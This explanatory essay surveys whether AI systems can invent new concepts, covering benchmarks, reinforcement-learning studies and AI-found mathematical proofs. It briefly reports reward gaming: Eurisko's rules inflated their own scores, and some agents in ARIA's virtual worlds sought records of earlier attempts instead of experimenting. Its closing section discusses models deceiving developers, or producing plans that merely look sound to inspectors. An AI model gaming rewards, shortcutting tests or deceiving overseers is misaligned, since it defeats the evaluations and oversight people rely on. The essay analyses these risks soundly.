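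Shalyt and colleagues do not think that inventing new concepts is the main difficulty. They sort discoveries in physics into three categories. Category A covers new solutions and capabilities, such as predicting how a protein folds. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's. Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. They find AI discoveries in categories A and B but none in C. They admit that the boundaries are loose. Karl Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations, for example, formally belongs in category A, although it led physicists to black holes.

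Shalyt and colleagues think a large enough search will always turn up new ideas, and the hard part is judging which strange idea is worth years of work. Leading physicists seem to have a sense of this that they rarely write down, so a model has little to learn it from. Developers also train models to give answers that most people find plausible, which makes the models less likely to pursue an unpopular idea for a decade, as Einstein did. This explanation is reasonable, but Shalyt and colleagues offer no experiment to support it, and most unpopular ideas in physics are unpopular because they are wrong.

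### Two conditions for a useful new term

Cao and Yang divide the problem in a similar way. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing new basic terms and keeping them for later use. The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging which new terms are worth keeping.

They state their two tests for a useful term as formal conditions. Let S(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a fixed amount of search, and let S be infinite if the system finds none. S′(f) is the same quantity after the system adds a new term. The first condition, *amortised compression*, requires that

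length of the term's definition + sum of S′(f) over all tasks < sum of S(f) over all tasks

The second, *feasibility extension*, requires that for some tasks S(f) is infinite but S′(f) is not.

For example, suppose a system opens locks by pressing two buttons, A and B, and can make a million attempts at each lock. There are 2ⁿ codes of length n, so a million attempts cover every code of up to 18 presses. After opening a few locks, the system detects that ABBAB keeps appearing in the codes, and it adds a button C that presses ABBAB. The definition takes 6 symbols, one for the name and five for the presses.

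| Code | Length with A and B | Length with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| ABBAB twice | 10 | 2 |
| ABBAB, A, ABBAB | 11 | 3 |
| ABBAB three times | 15 | 3 |
| ABBAB five times | 25 (out of reach) | 5 |

The first three codes originally took 36 presses. With the new button they take 8, or 14 including the definition, so the button meets the first condition on these locks. The system could not open the fourth lock before, because there are more than 33 million codes of 25 presses. With three buttons there are only 363 codes of up to five presses, so the system now opens it easily. The button therefore meets the second condition too.

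The example also shows a flaw in the conditions as Cao and Yang write them. If the sums include the fourth lock, the right-hand side of the first condition is infinite. Any definition that makes every lock solvable then passes, however long it is. The first condition is informative only for tasks the system could already solve.

New terms also make searching harder. With three buttons, a million attempts cover only codes of up to 12 presses. The system could previously open a lock with a 15-press code that never contains ABBAB, but now it can't unless it learns when not to press C.

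A more serious limitation is that the first condition measures a new term by the length of its definition in the old language. This works for button C and every other definable concept (grade 3), but the formula can't be applied to a new primitive (grade 4), which has no such definition. Cao and Yang's example of negative numbers fits their argument better than it fits their formula.

### DreamCoder's growing library

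Cao and Yang discuss one system that does extend its own vocabulary. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, writes short programs to solve tasks such as rearranging lists or drawing figures. It starts with a few basic functions and alternates between two phases:

1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks, and a neural network suggests which functions to try.
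2. While "asleep", it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and turns the most useful ones into new library functions. It also trains the network on the solved tasks and on problems that it makes up from the library.

The training during sleep deals with the difficulty of the 15-press lock by teaching the network when a function is likely to help. On list tasks, DreamCoder built a function that finds the largest number in a list, used it to build another that finds the nth largest, and used that one to sort lists. Without those steps, the sorting program would have been much too long to find.

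DreamCoder therefore meets both conditions, but Cao and Yang call it a bounded case because people chose the language, the tasks and the test of success. They place it on the third of four rungs. The lowest rung is an ordinary assistant that answers questions, and the highest would be a system that invents both its own terms and its own standards for judging them. They know of no system on the highest rung. DreamCoder's functions are also definable by construction, as were the quantities that AI-Newton found.

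They go further and imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model with no training in mathematics. They claim that no current system would form the concept of number from such scenes and keep it for later use. They report no experiment, and the claim seems too broad. AlphaZero formed the concept of a piece's value without a name for it, and used it in every later game. The claim is more convincing for a language model in ordinary use, because its weights no longer change and it loses any abstraction it works out in a conversation unless it can store it somewhere.

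The verifier gap comes in two forms. Sometimes a test exists but is slow, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In other cases nobody can yet say what a good result would look like. A system could try to improve its own standards, but this can go wrong, as it did with Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s. Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb, including those it used to decide which rules to keep. Some rules then gained high scores by exploiting the scoring, including one that added its own name to the list of rules credited with other rules' discoveries.

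Lenat's earlier program, AM, had seemed to invent one mathematical concept after another. He later concluded that much of this came from the programming language, in which small random changes to a short program often produced meaningful mathematics.

### Five worlds with unfamiliar laws

One way to test what models can do is to put them in a world whose laws they cannot have read about. ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, describes such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). The agency built five virtual worlds based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules that make experiments turn out completely differently than they would on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they do not end up in training data.

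The system that explores these worlds, Albert, divides the work of a language model into five roles:

1. The Explorer makes some first observations with the world's instruments, of which there are three to six.
2. The Theorist reads the results and proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
3. The Director chooses which hypothesis to test, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
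4. The Technician carries out the experiment, and the work returns to the Theorist.
5. The Chronicler condenses old records when they become too long for the model to read at once.

A run can last up to 24 hours. Two language models then compare the submitted theory with the hidden rules, and people checked many of their verdicts. The results for the two most recent models were uneven:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
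|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | all rules but one | all rules |
| Chemistry | all 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

Each of the last three worlds had rules that no model found, but overall scores rose sharply over about six months of model releases.

The scoring is generous in two ways. Each model has three attempts at every world, and only its best counts. A model with an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 rules in one attempt, but about 3.4 in its best of three. ARIA also does not deduct points for wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting a long list of guesses. However, a partly correct rule earns nothing.

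In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another.

A model that succeeds in one of these worlds has to set aside statements that appear as true in its training data. In the case of negative numbers, having to do this was the sign of a new primitive. But training data also include many fantasy novels and descriptions of games, so models are already familiar with the idea that a world might have different laws. A new law also need not contain a new concept. For example, "Heavier animals breed faster" is false on Earth but uses only ordinary terms. Since the worlds' actual rules are secret, outsiders cannot check how many of them contain no new concept.

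GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both learned from data that describe catalysts, genes, forces and hidden causes, and that include a lot about how to design experiments. Albert shows that they can use this knowledge to discover rules that nobody told them, but it cannot show whether a model trained without those concepts would have formed them. ARIA also expresses uncertainty about whether models can invent new categories.

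### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small video games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore the game, work out how it responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. The Decoder reported that the best score by a leading model at launch was about 0.5 per cent.

Scores on these games depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. In one early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-made harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. People had apparently built much of the solution into the harness.

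By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the organisers' Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that it can build on earlier work. The comparison is not exact, because the model used its maximum reasoning effort for the first score and only high effort for the second. The first run cost $26,000 and the second $19,000. It seems that the model could work out nearly all the games, and that much of what held it back on the Standard harness was losing track of what it had already worked out. This supports Cao and Yang's view that a system needs a way to keep its new abstractions,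 although in this case better record-keeping was enough.

Another entry bears directly on Zahavy's remedy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July 2026 score of 100 per cent on the public demonstration games for Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann and two colleagues. Tycho can write a program that simulates the game, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The score is self-reported and covers only public games, which developers can study in advance. Even so, the result suggests that a language model can build a simulated world for itself when it needs one, at least for a simple game.

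Winning these games is also far from inventing general relativity. The rules can be new to the player, but doors, keys, moving objects and goals are common in models' training data. A model that wins has probably combined familiar ideas correctly (grade 2) and perhaps defined a few useful new ones.

### Altered laws and the problem of choosing

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, stayed closer to real science by collecting 118 problems from published research, such as how the shaking from an earthquake weakens with distance. For each problem, AI agents proposed altered versions of a published formula. For earthquakes, they might add a term for the energy the ground absorbs. The researchers fitted the best version to real data and hid it in a simulator. The model under test could then choose inputs, observe the noisy results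 and submit a formula.

GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42 per cent of the problems. The average across 14 models was only 12 to 13 per cent, and it hardly depended on whether the models already knew the published formula. Knowing the formula helped models find the published part of the law but not the new part. They found the published part in 92 per cent of cases when all of them could recall the formula and in 61 per cent when none could. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the published formula, but none found the complete altered version.

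GPT-6 also recovered the complete law in 39 per cent of the problems where no model could recall the published formula, so memory is a poor explanation for its success. However, the researchers told the models which quantities mattered, so the models only had to find a new way to combine them. They didn't have to invent a new quantity, as chemists did when one atomic weight for lead turned out not to be enough. The hidden terms also came from AI agents, so they may be terms that a language model would readily think of. ARIA has the same worry about virtual worlds that models help to design.

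In a related test on fixed sets of real data, Huang and colleagues found evidence that judging ideas is harder than having them. They scored formulas from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for the best published one. The best formula that GPT-5.4-mini tried scored 0.14 higher on average than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 0.03 to 0.04.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.4-mini to choose among five of its own final answers. In 60 per cent of cases, another answer was at least as good as the one it chose on both accuracy and scientific plausibility, and better on one. Stronger models seem to have less of this problem. But these tests had a clear standard of success, so they provide little evidence about the harder form of the verifier gap, in which that standard is missing.

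### Published problems and different solutions

Judging whether an idea is good is also the weak point of *AInstein*. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues first described the project in 2025 as a test of whether a model can rediscover scientific concepts from first principles when the question contains none of the field's terminology. Their later version, also from 2025, is less ambitious. A language model turned the abstracts of 1,214 machine-learning papers into problem descriptions that left out the solutions. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them in response to criticism.

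A language model judged the proposals feasible and complete for more than 70 per cent of the problems, but they closely matched the published solution for less than 19 per cent. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign of real problem-solving, since a model that relied on memory should have reproduced the published answers. But the model that judged the proposals had also written some of them, and nobody carried out the proposed research.

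Twenty human experts also compared the model's proposals with published solutions, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better in 73.5 per cent of comparisons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because experiments had already exposed the limitations of the published methods, while almost any benefit can be claimed for a proposal that hasn't been tested.

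The project also began with problems that researchers had already identified as worth solving. Shalyt and colleagues argue that in physics, finding the right question is often the discovery itself. In the case of relativity, few physicists in 1907 thought Newton's theory of gravity was a problem.

The models did worst when a solution required an analogy with a distant field. The study used GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so this result may already be out of date. Einstein needed the ability to draw such analogies in 1912, when he had the physical idea of general relativity but not the mathematics. He turned to Grossmann, who knew that geometers had worked out decades earlier how to describe curved spaces.

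## Does training by trial and error take a language model beyond what it read?

Training by trial and error can take a language model well beyond what it could do after reading alone, mainly by making it reliable at combining skills it already had. In 2026, AI systems settled some famous open problems in mathematics by combining known ideas. Mathematicians who have studied these proofs closely call some of them ingenious, but have not yet described one that opened a new theory.

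### Rewards that a program can check

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program scores a language model's written solutions, and the score is the reward. A solution gets 1 point if its final answer is exactly right, or if its code passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to show the model a method, so it could in principle find one that no person has written down, as AlphaZero did in chess.

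To find out whether it has, researchers compare the trained model with the *base model* it started from. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has only two problems, A and B:

| Model | Chance on A | Chance on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
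|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model does nearly four times as well on a single attempt. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model never solves B. Training made the model repeat a method that works on A and lose a rarer one it needed for B.

### Giving the base model more attempts

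Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The models trained by trial and error solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but on every mathematics test the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

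Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses. One of the tests was AIME, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved seven such problems on AIME. One case was unclear, but the model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The results for programming were similar, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

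Yue and colleagues conclude that a trained model's reasoning stays within the limits of its base model. As further evidence, they showed that the base model gave a fairly high probability to solutions the trained model had written, though they checked only two problems. But a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Yue and colleagues accept this, but reply that their base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts, a feasible number. A claim that a solution was "already in" the base model therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, just as Cao and Yang's test for a useful new term needs a limit on search.

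A different kind of training, *distillation*, did extend what a model could do. In distillation, a small model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model did consistently better than its base model, even when both had many attempts at each problem. One would expect this, because a long written solution carries far more information than a mark of 0 or 1. But the small model is still learning from text it reads, so distillation cannot explain where the stronger model got its methods.

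### Why longer training can give a different answer

Soon after Yue and colleagues published their results, a team at Nvidia reported the opposite for a method called ProRL (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code and logic puzzles, whereas Yue and colleagues used 2,000 problems to compare training methods. On some puzzles, the starting model failed at every attempt and the trained model succeeded, though part of that gain may have come from learning the puzzles' format. On several mathematics tests, the trained model did no better than the starting model, or did worse, when both were allowed many attempts per problem, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

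Both teams can be right, because improvements on each step multiply over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model solves the 20-step problem 36 per cent of the time. Pass@256 would show a new ability, even though the base model could already do every step. On a three-step problem, the base model would succeed about once in eight attempts, so pass@256 would show no gain.

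The training has to start with problems that the model sometimes solves. A common method, which Yue and colleagues also used, generates eight attempts at each problem and compares their scores. If all eight fail, the method has nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, at least one of the eight succeeds about 15 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a million, that happens about once in 125,000 sets. A model therefore has to work up from easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in this order does take models beyond what the base model can do.

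The best test of this explanation would control everything a model had read. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) comes close by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the new problems were slightly too hard for the model. A model could also transfer its reasoning to a new kind of story only if pre-training had included a little of that kind.

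### Chaining made-up functions

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested new combinations more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function might reverse a word and another might add an "x" at the end, so applying the first and then the second to "cat" gives "tacx". A language model first learned each function separately. The researchers then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for solving problems that applied one function after another.

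After practising on pairs of functions, the model could handle longer chains it had never practised. Practice on single functions was not enough, and neither was ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. The model seems to have learned something general about carrying a result from one step to the next.

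*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its problems used arithmetic in which only the remainder matters, as on a clock, and in each part the model had to apply a function or undo one. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a lot if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it didn't help at all, even though the model could do each part separately. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began with a model trained on a large part of the web, which contains plenty of multi-step calculation. That model was probably already familiar with using one answer in the next step, even though the functions were new to it.

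Chaining also helps with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second, and then tested them on chains of three. Accuracy was 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion weights, compared with 40 per cent after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

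These are all new combinations (grade 2). *OMEGA* (2025) also tested for more than this, using three categories of problem based on Boden's kinds of creativity. Exploratory problems need a known method on a harder case, compositional problems need two known methods together, and transformative problems need a different strategy from the one that worked in training. In a transformative problem, for example, a model that has practised adding up short lists of numbers might have to sum the first million whole numbers, which is easier by pairing 1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999 and so on.

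After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69 per cent on the separate skills but improved much less on problems that combined them. Training on finding greatest common divisors and on finding the roots of polynomials gave no improvement on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The old strategy already solved every training problem, so finding another would not have raised the models' scores. The orbit models stayed with ellipses for a similar reason.

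*OMEGA* tested strategies that were new to the model but already known to people, so even a perfect score would not have shown a new primitive. Since those 2025 results, stronger models have solved problems that no one had known how to solve.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements from AI companies are a poor guide to how often this happens. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that they report only successes, so nobody can work out a success rate. The announcements can also be wrong about what is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions in published papers.

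*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a fairer test, created for the research organisation Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It could consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. It had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, the proof-checking language.

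GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. It succeeded in all six attempts at one of these problems and all four at another, but in only two of four at a third and one of three at each of the other two. As with pass@k, a single attempt understates what the model can do. But Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

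According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the standard library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

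These results show what a trained system can do, but they do not isolate the effect of trial and error. Outsiders cannot run the base model behind GPT-6 Astra to check whether it would find the same proofs given enough attempts.

### What was new in the unit distance proof?

That 18-page proof concerns a problem Erdős posed in 1946. Among n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart? The corners of a square with sides 1 unit long give four such pairs. For large n, Erdős used a square grid. On a grid with spacing 1, a point in the middle has 16 other points at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². If the grid shrinks by a factor of √65, all 16 are 1 unit away.

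Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by another suitable prime, 17, gives 1,105, and a point has 32 neighbours at a distance of √1,105. Each further suitable prime doubles the number of neighbours again, but the distances grow, so the grid needs more points. The number of neighbours per point therefore grows more slowly than n^ε for any fixed ε above zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better.

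In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and nine mathematicians' comments on it. Each point (a, b) on Erdős's grid corresponds to the number a + bi, where i² = −1. In this number system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and choosing between such factors produces different points at the same distance from the origin. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system. The AI proof instead uses a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, where each prime splits into more factors.

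If f measures the size of the number system, there are at most about A^f points, and each has on average at least B^f neighbours at distance 1, where A and B are constants above 1. The number of neighbours is therefore at least n^ε with

ε = log B / log A

This does not shrink as f grows, so the conjecture is false. In the simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, later raised ε to about 0.014 by sharpening each step.

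Almost every ingredient of the proof was already in the literature. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s that suitable sequences of number systems exist, and others had used them to build codes and pack spheres. The method for finding the points at distance 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The proof is a new combination of these techniques, applied where nobody had managed to apply them before.

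The combination was not obvious, though. Sawin explains that the natural approach is to replace Erdős's number system with another fixed one and use more primes. Every such system gives essentially the same result, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size, and a search that only followed small improvements would have stopped there too.

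Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it. For this proof, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise the best known construction. Sawin proposed a third hint, to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. Each extra bit in a hint doubles the number of possible hints, so a system could feasibly try every 20-bit hint, but not every 100-bit hint. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof are fairly short, and that a celebrated human proof about a related problem would need longer ones. He does not expect AI to stay limited to proofs that need only short hints.

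The mathematicians disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one, although nobody had a reason to ask. Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and concluded that such models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom would have expected a proof of the conjecture to supply powerful new tools for geometry, and he regrets that the counterexample supplies none.

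The model refuted a statement that most experts believed. But the statement had not been proved, and the model refuted it using concepts the experts already had, so its idea is not a new primitive concept.

### A short proof about trees

Gowers was relieved to hear that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a general statement that had been open since 1962. It was one of the five problems that Astra settled for Adamczewski and Bloom.

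The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by links. A *tree* is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every possible tree with k points. For example, take k = 3 and a network of six people joined by telephone lines. Three lines can join the people in pairs, but a fourth has to give somebody two lines, and those two lines form a tree with three points.

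Astra's proof goes through all n! orderings of the network's n points and, for each one, counts the links from the first point. If the network has m links, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. The proof then shows, by building up the tree step by step, that this total cannot exceed (k − 2)n! if the network is missing some tree with k points. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links than that contains every tree with k points.

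Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It uses only existing terms, but it defines a quantity for the purpose, the number of ways in which a copy of the tree appears early in the order. On a generous reading, this quantity is a definable concept (grade 3), though it is too early to say whether it will be useful elsewhere. Bloom considers another of Astra's five solutions the most difficult and says that people will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

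In another case, described in Physics World, mathematicians had approached an Erdős problem through probability theory for 60 years, as Erdős had. A language model took a different route and found a proof less than a page long. Neither proof needed new theory, which suggests that some well-known problems had stayed open because people kept trying the same approach.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims at least some progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. It claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. If most of the others are correct, skill at finding counterexamples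 cannot explain the model's success.

Independent checking is far from complete. About 42 per cent of the main results come with a Lean proof. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

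OpenAI says that one prompt to a single AI agent produced nearly every paper. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model. The claim matters for judging whether the AI went beyond the concepts it was trained on, because a detailed prompt could supply the key idea.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026) looks for new mathematical devices in these proofs. Its researchers had an AI system pick up to about three devices from each group of results, search the literature for anything similar, and grade how new each device was. They then reviewed the mathematics but did not repeat every search. Their highest grade, "new", covers any object, inequality or form of proof for which the search found no precedent, even if all its parts are classical. A device graded "new" could therefore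 be only a definable concept, or not a concept at all.

### What a proof checker can reward

A proof checker is an excellent source of rewards in one respect, because it rejects faulty arguments however persuasive they are. The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stated conjecture from Lean's three standard axioms. It can also verify proofs of statements that cover infinitely many cases, which nobody could check by calculation.

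However, the proof checker does not verify that the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 8 equals 0. The rule "subtract b from a, add b again, and you get a" is false for these numbers, because 5 − 8 + 8 equals 8. A system could earn a reward for disproving the rule without discovering anything about arithmetic.

Even a correct formal proof may not help people understand a written one. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a formal proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem. If so, mathematicians have been struggling to read a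 different proof from the one the computer checked.

A proof checker such as Lean cannot judge whether a definition is worth having. Suppose a system calls a number "zib" if it is prime and its digits add up to 11. Lean will accept the definition and a proof that 29 is zib. In training, a new concept earns a reward only if it helps to prove a statement that somebody has already written down. This can encourage useful definable concepts, much as solving tasks did for DreamCoder. But it does not reward a concept that is useful only for questions nobody has asked yet, which is the harder form of the verifier gap.

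Researchers have started trying to measure novelty automatically. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that a theorem's absence from Lean's standard library is a poor test of novelty, because the theorem may be trivial or may have appeared in an ordinary paper that nobody has translated into Lean. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, instead scores how unexpected a proof's ingredients are, given the proofs of similar theorems in an earlier version of the library. The score agreed with the majority of three expert raters on 53 of 76 pairs of proofs, where chance would give about 38. It got 11 of 12 textbook contrasts right, but only 42 of the other 64 pairs. A reward based on this score would also favour proofs that are merely odd.

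### Do mathematicians do anything different?

Someone who calls the AI proofs recombination can point to the unit distance result, whose parts came from other people's papers. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) sets out the reply that a combination nobody had noticed is not trivial, because it can open up new research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small change to a known method can be enough to solve a famous problem. Much of what mathematicians publish would therefore count as recombination too.

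Both sides of this question can cite a reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had obtained a proof using Claude. 72news.ru (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that researchers verified it within about a week, but this second-hand account is thin evidence. Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, called the supposed proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.

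But people did build those structures, so human mathematics has included more than recombination. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that building them differs in kind from recombination. A system that searches for proofs looks among candidates of a type fixed by the problem, and more computing power makes the search more thorough without adding new types. The paper presents this as a bet, which would be lost if a system proposed a new category of object that later turned out to be valuable. Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at formulating definitions and building theories.

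The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that could help settle the matter, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes as the "AlphaZero Test". A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the coefficients in the product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴… = x − 24x² + 252x³ − …

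In 1916, Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the coefficient of xᵖ is no larger in size than 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the limit is about 90.5 and the coefficient is −24. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974, using a theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had developed for studying the solutions of equations. A prover that succeeded might have invented a comparable theory or found a short proof that everyone else had missed, so somebody would have to read the proof to find out which.

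## If a concept is kept out of the training data, does the model rebuild it?

A model can rebuild a good part of a withheld concept if the rest of its training data depend on that concept. There is little sign so far that it recovers facts the other data do not imply. In Sarnak's AlphaZero Test, people would withhold a theory from a system, hoping it reinvents the theory. Most people who withhold something from a model instead want a capable system that stays ignorant of a particular subject, such as how to make a biological weapon or manipulate people.

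### Systems that know nothing about people

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes one such plan, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so that it could design an engine or prove a theorem without learning how people think. It would then be much less able to trick its developers than a system that understands human behaviour in detail.

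Hubinger refers to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Human values are hard to write down, so many plans for safe AI have the system learn them from what people say and do. Kumar and Garrabrant think this approach has neglected risks. One is that the system's work becomes harder to check. Suppose a system designs a railway network and engineers inspect the plan. If the system knows nothing about engineers, their approval is good evidence that the plan is sound. But if it can predict what engineers approve of, it may have found a plan that merely looks sound to them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that building AI systems that don't model humans would be difficult. It would also rule out some useful kinds of supervision, because a system that learns from human supervisors learns about them too.

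STEM AI would keep the concept of people out of the training data, but the data would still contain traces of them. A collection of engineering problems might include doors about 2 metres high, seats for loads of about 80 kg and alarms that sound at 3,000 hertz. A capable model could infer that somebody of a certain size, weight and hearing range uses these things. It would need to infer far more to be able to lie to them, and no one knows how much more a stronger model could infer. Besides restricting the data, Hubinger wants developers to inspect the model's internals to make sure it is not representing anything outside its subject.

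### A test that needs the concept to come back

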